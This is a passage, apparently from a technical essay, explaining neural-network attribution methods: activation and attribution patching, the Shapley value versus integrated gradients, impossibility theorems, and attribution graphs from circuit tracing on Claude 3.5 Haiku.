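Some researchers want a score that depends less on the particular input. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) treat attribution as a question about cause and effect. They set one input to a new value and see how the output changes. A tiny change corresponds to the gradient, and a change to zero corresponds to ablation. They object that other inputs can distort the result. For example, if y = ab and both baselines are 2, integrated gradients assigns a score of 3.5 to a when a is 3 and b is 5. When b is 100 instead,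 the score for a rises to 51, although a has still only moved from 2 to 3. They call this misleading and propose averaging the effect of a over the possible values of the other inputs.

The higher score seems reasonable, however, for explaining what happened on this input. Moving a from 2 to 3 adds 100 to y when b is 100, but only 5 when b is 5. The averaged score describes how much a matters in general, which is closer to what people want to learn from a weight.

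### Why this output and not another

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Somebody who asks why a network labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever" may want to know why it did not choose "beagle". The target is then the difference between the two class scores. For all four rules,

attribution to (s₁ − s₂) = attribution to s₁ − attribution to s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. Suppose a fur detector adds 3 to both classes, while an ear detector adds 1 to "Labrador retriever" and subtracts 0.5 from "beagle". Fur is the largest reason for the Labrador score, but it contributes nothing to the difference. The ear detector contributes 1.5. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a display for this kind of comparison, which shows the channels that support each of two candidate classes.

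### Using a second prompt as the baseline

A baseline of zero makes little sense for most parts of a language model, because their activations may never be near zero in normal use. *Activation patching* takes the baseline from a second prompt instead. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one important detail, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They then copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure the change in the target, which is often a difference in logits, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Components that detect English text or predict that a city name comes next should behave similarly on both prompts, so patching them should have little effect.

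In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), with δ = a′ − a

where M is the target, a is the component's activation on the prompt being run, and a′ is its activation on the other prompt. This is single ablation with a different replacement value.

Copying an activation into the run that gives the correct answer tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary. Copying an activation from that run into the other one tests whether it is sufficient to produce the correct answer. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, disrupting one changes nothing, but inserting the correct activation for either one restores the answer. If both components have to work together, disrupting either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not help. Later components sometimes compensate for a disrupted one,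 which can also make an important component look unnecessary.

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

This is gradient times activation, with the activation measured from its value on the second prompt. The estimate can be wrong, as the worked neuron shows. Suppose the second source, which has a weight of −2, is at 0 on the original input and at 1 on another. The estimated effect of changing it to 1 is −2 × 1 = −2, but the output starts at 0.6 and cannot go below 0, so the true effect is −0.6. In the opposite direction, the neuron starts switched off, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, although changing the source back to 0 would raise the output by 0.6.

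*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a variant that addresses the second problem by averaging the gradient along the line between the two prompts. This is integrated gradients with the second prompt as its baseline. In the example, the gradient is −2 for the first 30 per cent of the way from 0 to 1 and zero afterwards, so its average is −0.6, which equals the true effect.

### How accurate the estimates are

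Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7.4 and 68.7 per cent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. Four of the combinations show how much the results can improve with better methods. In the "names" task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to continue with the other.

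| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Second-order correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | too expensive | 3.5% |

Their correction accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The simplest form adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where H measures how fast each gradient changes. The version in the table divides the move into five steps and corrects each one. A single step can overshoot. For names in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent. The method also assumes smooth nonlinearities. The slope of a ReLU changes only at zero, so for the worked neuron the single-step correction is zero and the estimate remains −2.

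Most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. When Zhang and Wang tried to correct a neuron's score using only the curve of its own nonlinearity, the error exceeded 750 per cent. Such errors can hide important components. One attention head in GPT-2, already known to detect repeated words, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang also flag potentially unreliable estimates by the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. In Pythia-410M, this method flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

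Another way to reduce the error is to run activation patching on a few components and use the errors found there to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in an example with GPT-2. On a single prompt, many of the errors also have the same sign. They therefore measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Learning corrections from earlier prompts is riskier. It reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual questions, but increased it by 52 per cent when one model did the names task.

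The accuracy of attribution estimates in one model is weak evidence of their accuracy in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of activation patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. All these figures measure agreement with activation patching, whose results are correct only for the chosen second prompt and target. A component's true effect could be different with another second prompt.

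### Which channels supported a label

In an image classifier, every channel has a separate attribution at each position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* takes a class score as the target and sums these attributions in two ways. *Spatial attribution* sums over all channels at one position and shows where in the photograph the support for a label came from. *Channel attribution* sums over all positions for one channel and shows which detector the support came from. For a photograph of a Labrador, the floppy-ear detector is among the channels that support "Labrador retriever". A reader can select the channel to see where it fired, which other classes it supported, and which earlier channels contributed to it.

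Either sum can hide large effects that cancel out. If a channel adds 2 to a class score at one position and subtracts 1.8 at another, its total is 0.2, so it appears barely relevant. Showing every neuron separately would avoid this, but there are tens of thousands. Olah and his colleagues therefore grouped neurons with matrix factorisation, and noted that what to factorise depends on the question. Groups that reproduce the activations describe what the network detected, those that reproduce the gradients describe what would change its behaviour, and those that reproduce the attributions describe what caused its present behaviour.

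Olah and his colleagues also had to modify the gradients for their spatial maps. InceptionV1's max-pooling steps pass on only the largest value in each small area, so the gradient goes only to the position that held that value. This produced noise and checkerboard patterns. They instead shared the gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations, and cancelled the remaining checkerboard. The maps became easier to read, but their scores no longer measured exactly how fast the output would change. The researchers were demonstrating ways to display attributions, and thought almost any other attribution method could replace theirs.

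### Class scores in an activation atlas

The class labels in an activation atlas come from the same rule. For an activation vector h at one position, the attribution to a class is

h · ∇ₕ logit

the sum, over all channels, of activation times gradient. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averages this over all the activations in a cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average. The attributions are exact in the last layer before the output and approximate in earlier layers.

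For the class "fireboat", the last layer has areas that strongly support the label as a whole. A few layers earlier, the support comes from separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so mainly the water or the background buildings separate the two classes. An area can also support a label for something it doesn't show. Open water supports "starfish" and "sea lion", for example, because those animals usually appear in photographs of the sea.

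Averaging attributions over many photographs shows which labels an activation tends to support, rather than why the network chose a label for one photograph. In early layers, the average is very small and the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture can support many different classes depending on what surrounds it.

An atlas can also compare two classes by arranging activations according to the difference between their attributions to each class. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic whose strongest class was "steam locomotive". The researchers suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", noodles were on the wok side but close to the middle, where the difference in attribution is smaller. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a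 frying pan had a weaker effect than the researchers' other examples, as the smaller difference would suggest.

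## Why an attribution is not always well defined

In the last section, different rules gave the worked neuron's first source scores of 0.6, 0.33 and 0.35 for the same input and weights. The arithmetic was correct each time. There is a good argument that the question of which score is the source's real contribution has no answer until somebody makes it more specific.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

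1. An attribution divides an outcome among its sources.
2. Where the sources interact, part of the outcome belongs to no single one of them.
3. Dividing that part requires a rule and a baseline.
4. The network contains neither.

Two sources are enough to make the second step exact. Let y(a, b) be the output, with a baseline of zero for both sources. Then

y(a, b) − y(0, 0) = A + B + I

where A = y(a, 0) − y(0, 0) is the effect of a alone, B = y(0, b) − y(0, 0) is the effect of b alone, and I, the *interaction*, is whatever remains. If the output is just a weighted sum of the sources, I is zero and there is nothing left to divide. In the worked neuron, the first source alone raises the output by 0.1 and the third alone doesn't raise it at all. The other 0.5 is interaction.

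The rules differ in how they assign I. If we add a source alone to the baseline and record the rise, we leave I out, so a scores A. If we remove a source from the full input and record the drop, a scores A + I, and b's score also includes all of I. The Shapley value gives half of I to each source. Integrated gradients also divides I between them, but in proportions that depend on how the output changes between the baseline and the input.

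The weights determine the output for every input, including y(a, 0) and y(0, b), so once somebody has chosen a baseline, anyone can measure A, B and I by running the network. The fourth step still holds, because these measurements don't settle how to assign I to the sources, and even the size of I depends on the baseline. For example, if y = ab and both sources are 1, a baseline of zero for both makes the whole output interaction, because changing either source alone leaves the output at zero. If the baseline is a = 0 and b = 1, only a has changed, so a gets all the credit and there is no interaction. If it is a = 1 and b = 0, b gets all the credit.

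### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument in *Annotation: the analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), against attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin held that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of an individual event is due to each.

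Scientists could not say how many inches of one man's height came from his genes, so they had asked instead how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with variation in genes. Lewontin objected that this replaced the original question almost without anyone noticing, and that the answer depends on the population. Suppose one genotype does better in the cold and another in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis shows a strong genetic effect, even if the two genotypes do equally well on average over the whole range of temperatures.

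He thought geneticists should study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For a network, the equivalent is the function it computes. Researchers can run a network on any combination of values, whereas geneticists can't raise the same person in two environments. For two sources that are each either at their baseline or at their actual value, the table has four entries. These entries determine the scores given by removal, adding alone and the Shapley value. Each rule reduces the four entries to two numbers, one per source, but does so differently.

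Lewontin's conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the Shapley value does assign quantities to interacting causes. But the Shapley value comes from a theory about people who share the cost of a service. They can agree that a certain division is fair, though they couldn't find it by inspecting the bill.

### Three small cases

Small formulas show how much the rules' scores can differ. In each formula, a and b are both 1, the baseline is zero and the output is 1. With inputs of 0 or 1, the first formula behaves like a logical OR and the second like a logical AND. The table gives the score for a, then the score for b.

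| Rule | OR: a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1) | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Product: ab² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Removal | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Adding alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |

In the OR unit, either source alone is enough to bring the output to 1. Removing a has no effect because b keeps the output at 1, and the reverse is also true. Removal scores alone would therefore suggest that neither source matters, although removing both would bring the output to 0. In the AND unit, removing either source brings the output to 0, and adding either one alone leaves it at 0. Removal scores therefore add up to 0 for the OR unit and 2 for the AND unit, while scores for adding each source alone add up to 2 and 0, respectively.

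The Shapley value and integrated gradients give the same scores for both units, because the two scores must add up to 1 and there is no reason to favour either source. They differ on the product ab², where a and b play different roles. Integrated gradients uses a path on which both sources equal t, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for a is b² = t², which averages 1/3, and the gradient for b is 2ab = 2t², which averages 2/3. The Shapley value uses only the outputs with each source at 0 or 1. Whichever source is switched to 1 second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half when averaged over the two orders.

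The formula doesn't require a straight path either. If b rises as t while a rises as t², the scores are 1/2 each. If one of them finishes rising before the other starts, the one that rises second gets the whole score. A suitable path can produce any split. Language models do multiply activations together, as in the neurons with a gate value and an in value.

### Necessary sources and sufficient sources

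As with activation patching, removing a source tests whether it is necessary, and adding it alone tests whether it is sufficient. Each source is sufficient but not necessary in the OR unit, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND unit.

Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, used the distinction between necessity and sufficiency to compare attribution methods for image classifiers. To measure necessity, they removed pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. To measure sufficiency, they added pixels to a blank baseline image in the same order and recorded how quickly the class score rose. Some methods were better at finding necessary pixels and others at finding sufficient ones, but none was best at both.

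They also showed that the usual removal test can miss serious mistakes. Consider a model that outputs the larger of two inputs and ignores a third, with all three at 1. One method ranks the ignored input first, and another ranks it second, behind one of the useful inputs. If the inputs are removed in either order, the output stays at 1 until the last one is removed, so both methods get the same score.

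*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds a similar conflict in a trivial model that predicts whether a review is positive. One explanation gives each word its Shapley value, an average over many altered versions of the review. Another gives the smallest set of words that is enough for the model's answer on that review. The two can pick out different words, and the thesis regards them as equally valid.

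### Whether axioms can choose the rule

Some researchers reply that mathematics can choose the rule. They list properties that any reasonable attribution should have, called *axioms*, and prove that only one rule has them all. The Shapley value has four standard axioms:

- **Completeness**, as before: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Dummy:** a source that never affects the output scores zero.
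- **Symmetry:** if swapping two sources never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.
- **Linearity:** if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

When each source can only be present or absent, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. But activations can also take values in between, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that infinitely many rules then satisfy the axioms. Integrated gradients is one of them. Proving that only one rule works therefore requires more axioms.

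The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy *affine scale invariance*, which means that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores. Under some technical conditions, adding either of two further axioms leaves only one rule. *Demand monotonicity*, which leaves the Shapley value, requires that if raising a source's value never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that source's score. *Proportionality*, which leaves integrated gradients, requires scores to be proportional to the sources' values when the output depends only on the sum of the sources and the baseline is zero.

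Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each violate an axiom that the other satisfies. If y = (a + b)³, with a = 5 and b = 1, the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, but the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Now let y be the smaller of a and b, with a = 1 and b = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to a, because a limits it. If we raise a to 4, b becomes the limit, and a's integrated gradients score falls from 1 to 0, even though raising a can never lower the output. The Shapley value for a rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

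Both claims to uniqueness can be correct because they start from different lists of axioms. Choosing between the rules means choosing between demand monotonicity and proportionality, and nothing about the network gives a reason to prefer either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses the smaller-of-two example and calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

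Their claim that integrated gradients is the only *path method* that preserves symmetry also needed correction. Path methods average gradients along a route from baseline to input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, note that mixtures of paths can preserve symmetry too. The Shapley value is such a mixture, with one path for each order in which the sources can switch on. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, also report single-path counterexamples, which they credit to Lerma and Lucas's *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021).

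Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that several other lists of axioms do single out integrated gradients. One list adds affine scale invariance to symmetry and considers only paths on which no source reverses direction. Reaching the same method from several lists counts in its favour. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also shows formally that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions. The axioms therefore rule out many bad methods without identifying a single best one.

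Even people who agree on the Shapley value can get different scores, because they also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. They can replace it with a baseline value, or average the model's output over all the data that match the inputs still present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model takes inputs u and v and outputs v². In nearly all the data, u is 1 and v is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The output for that case is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Because v is always 5 when u is 5, averaging over matching data gives u half of the difference, about 11.25, while using a fixed baseline gives it zero.

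The same problem appears in a linear model that predicts how diabetes progresses. The model ignores seven of its ten inputs, but averaging over matching data gave those seven nonzero scores. An auditor using those scores to check whether a model relies on a forbidden input could wrongly conclude that it does. A linear model has no interactions between inputs, so the disagreement here comes entirely from how an input's absence is defined.

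### What the impossibility theorems prove

Axioms describe how scores should behave, but people usually want to use the scores for something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer about a model from one input's score, such as whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the output.

Take two models with a single input x:

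f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 1, and both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because x is the only source, completeness requires its score to equal the change in output, which is 1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. The score depends on the difference in output between two distant points, so it doesn't give the slope at the input, which is what the user wants to know.

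Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any rule that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value. Suppose the user has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, using only the score. The user's *sensitivity* is the chance of accepting the second description when it is true, and *specificity* is the chance of accepting the first when that is true, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem says that

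specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing at random does equally well.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and have almost any simple shape further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the behaviour.

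Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, misdescribes the result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but these properties do not let a user infer what happens near the input. The gradient violates completeness but can let a user infer this perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough.

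Real networks might avoid the theorem's worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 examples. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input. They found the correct answers by changing each input by up to 10 per cent of its spread in either direction.

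SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was rather harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and one pixel seldom means much alone, so the results on tabular data are harder to dismiss.

The paper also has a positive result, which is simply to ask the model. To find out whether the output depends on one input, a user can try n random values near the actual one and watch for a change. If the model's output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, this procedure never raises a false alarm and detects real sensitivity with a probability of at least

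1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the neighbourhood and ε is the smallest change in output that matters. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the sensitivity at least 92 per cent of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

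Users might want an attribution to point towards a change that would alter the model's decision, which is called *recourse*, and not to change abruptly when the input changes slightly. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that in general no single method can do both, and gives counterexamples for integrated gradients, SHAP and other popular methods.

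Suppose that a model with a single input, x, approves an application if x is at most −1 or at least 1, and the applicant can change x by up to 1. If x is just below 0, the applicant has to lower it, and if x is just above 0, the applicant has to raise it. The attribution must therefore be negative just below 0 and positive just above it, so if it changes smoothly, it must be zero at 0. An attribution of zero means no change is recommended, although moving in either direction would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that a method could instead return a set of attributions, which in this case would contain both directions.

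### Tests of attribution methods

Attributions have also been difficult to test by experiment, for a related reason. If removing the highest-scoring pixels barely changes a class score, the attribution might be wrong, the model might be behaving oddly, or the altered image might be unlike anything the model saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every test they could think of could not distinguish between these explanations.

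Some tests of attribution methods do not need a correct answer to compare against. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps changed. The maps from plain gradients did change. The maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned, however convincing they looked.

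Other researchers test attribution methods on models where they know in advance what the method should highlight. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier to give a chosen wrong label whenever an image contained a hidden pattern, called a trigger. They then ran 16 attribution methods on images containing the triggers. Many of the methods often failed to highlight the triggers, which is a failure whether one prefers the Shapley value or integrated gradients.

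Newer work suggests that attribution methods still disagree and that their disagreements are still hard to judge. According to Sarpong and Commey, an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the methods ranked the inputs identically. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on small models built for the purpose, which should make the correct attributions easy to state. For some of these models, however, it defines the correct attribution as the effect of setting an input to zero, so a method based on another rule could score lower because it measures something else. For one model, the benchmark has no correct attributions and uses a measure of stability instead.

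Attributions can also differ between models when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared accurate models of different types on 24 datasets and found that they often gave different attributions for the same data. It proves that these differences do not disappear with more data if the process that generated the data contains an interaction. Each attribution may still describe its own model correctly, because two models can make equally good predictions by computing different functions. But since the attributions differ, any one of them is poor evidence about the world that the model was trained to predict.

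Another option is to score the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the inputs. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) develops scores for interactions as well as for single inputs. For the AND unit, the scores are 0 for a, 0 for b and 1 for the two together, which is more informative than half each. This still requires a baseline, and the lists become long because even twenty sources have 190 pairs, not counting larger groups.

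### Relative to a question

The contribution of an input a is not well defined until someone says what to compare it with, but after that the answer is not arbitrary. Take an OR unit whose inputs a and b are both 1. Changing a to 0 while b stays at 1 lowers the output by 0. If both inputs start at 0, changing a to 1 raises it by 1. Researchers can check both numbers by running the network. The numbers do not contradict each other, because they come from different comparisons.

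On this view, having to choose a baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of an applicant whom a model has refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. A different baseline would suit someone checking the model for age discrimination. Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem, and recommend defining the task first and then looking for a method that solves it directly.

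This reply seems right, but it supports some rules better than others. Removing an input and adding it alone are both experiments that someone might have a reason to run. The Shapley value of 1/2 in the OR unit also has a precise meaning, as the average rise in output when a is added and the inputs are added in random order. But few people investigating a network want to know that average for its own sake. They want to know a's share of the credit, and they accept the average because its axioms seem fair, so the argument's third step still holds for them.

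The reply also requires people to state their question more specifically than "why did this neuron fire?" Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution, including the baseline and what it means for an input to be absent. They argue that every method makes such assumptions.

Some precise questions also have answers that cannot be expressed as one score per source. The OR unit's removal scores are both 0, the same as those of a unit that ignores both sources and always outputs 1. A researcher has to remove both sources at once to tell the two units apart.

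## Attribution graphs: fixing part of the computation

Attribution is exact between adjacent layers but becomes ambiguous when sources interact, as they do throughout a language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *circuit tracing*, a method that avoids this ambiguity. They replaced the model with a substitute in which one feature's direct effect on another is linear, then applied the simplest attribution rule, weight times activation. The result for one prompt is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the output.

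Much of the logic behind attribution graphs dates from 2024, when Dunefsky and colleagues traced features through transcoders. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also from 2024, Ge, Zhu and colleagues combined transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders for its attention layers. With the attention patterns fixed, every direct effect in their graph was linear. They proved that a target's activation then equals the sum of the attributions to the graph's starting points, such as the word embeddings.

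One of their examples was a sentence in which "WebM" occurs twice. On the second "Web", a feature promotes "M" as the next token. A single "M" feature at the first occurrence supplied 35 per cent of this feature's activation, and seven related features supplied another 33 per cent, mostly through one attention head. (A head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer, each with its own weights.)

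### Replacing the MLP layers

Transcoders trained separately for each layer often find the same feature again and again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with them had a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues shortened such paths with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the activations of that layer's features are

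f(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

and the substitute for the output of MLP layer n is

ŷ(n) = D(1→n) f(1) + D(2→n) f(2) + … + D(n→n) f(n)

Each E and D is a matrix of weights, for reading and writing respectively. JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training rewards a close match to the real MLP outputs and penalises active features.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model discussed earlier and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. The researchers estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip.

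When the transcoder replaces all the MLP layers, errors in one layer affect the next. For the 18-layer model, the substitute model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. An explanation of the substitute's output could therefore easily explain a wrong answer.

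### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

To close the gap, Ameisen and colleagues choose one prompt and make three changes:

1. They record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version at every token and layer, and add these differences back as constants.
2. They fix the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier one, at their values in the original model.
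3. They fix the normalisation denominators. A transformer repeatedly divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and these divisors also become constants.

The result is called a *local replacement model*. Its outputs and internal activations on the chosen prompt match the original model's exactly, but only because the added constants guarantee it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, since the error terms are specific to it.

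### What an edge measures

The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from source s to target t has the value

A(s→t) = f(s) × w(s→t)

where f(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the sum of the strengths of all the linear routes between them. Some of these routes go straight through the residual stream, and others go through attention heads. For an embedding or error node, the formula uses the vector that the node adds to the stream.

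Suppose a source on an earlier token has an activation of 2 and reaches the target through two attention heads. The first head's attention to that token is 0.5, and it would transmit the signal with a strength of 0.8 at full attention, so this route has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second head's attention is 0.1 and its strength at full attention is 1, so its route has a strength of 0.1. The two routes add up to 0.5, so the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If a token embedding contributes 0.7 and an error node contributes −0.2, the target's total input is 1 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.5.

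The edges add up to the target's input because the residual stream is the sum of what embeddings, features and errors add to it. Between a source and a target, the stream now passes only through operations that multiply by constants and add. JumpReLU is still nonlinear, but an edge starts after the source's JumpReLU and ends before the target's. Indirect effects, which pass through other features, can be nonlinear.

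Fixing the attention also determines how the graph divides credit for an interaction. In the example, the first head transmits 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. The graph attributes the whole 0.8 to the source whose signal the head carried, even though other features may have determined the attention of 0.5. This is equivalent to holding b at its actual value in the previous section's product y = ab and attributing all of y to a. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graph's attribution as well defined and principled. That is right for the local replacement model, but the attribution depends on the choice of what to hold constant.

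A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and call the resulting grid A. The total influence along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. The influence scores are less exact than the edge weights because they ignore whether an effect is positive or negative.

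### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In its attribution graph, some features on the two numbers represent the last digit, some the whole number, and some the approximate size. At the equals sign, these features feed three paths. On one path, as in the virtual weights for addition, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum with different precision, and include a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit and size features together activate features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

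The graph needs the intermediate "6 plus 9" feature because a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers can't detect, for example, that their sum is 5. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6.

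People still have to label the features. The researchers at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because they judged it by the texts on which it was active. They could correct such mistakes by plotting a feature's activation on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. No complete list of relevant inputs exists for a feature related to, say, harmful requests.

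An edge from "6 plus 9" to "sum ends in 5" means that the first feature supplied part of the second's input in the local replacement model. Haiku itself might still have given the same answer without the first feature. To test whether features affected the answer, the researchers changed activations in Haiku. They grouped similar features by hand, set each group to the negative of its original value, and measured the effect on later features and the answer. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during these tests.

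The suppression tests are better evidence for the separate paths than for any exact account of the arithmetic. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

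Some effects in such tests are also almost guaranteed. Suppressing a source weakens any feature it feeds directly, because the test uses the same fixed weights and attention as the graph. The informative results are the effects further downstream, such as the weaker "sum ends in 95" features and the changed answer.

The tests also often need larger changes than the graph would suggest. In another example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the feature for "A" as the acronym's second letter had only a minor effect, and the researchers had to set it to −5 times its original value to get a clear one. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The tests are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

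### How closely the graphs match the model

Individual examples could be unusually successful, so Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the method works more generally:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in reproducing MLP outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Completeness score | 0.80 |
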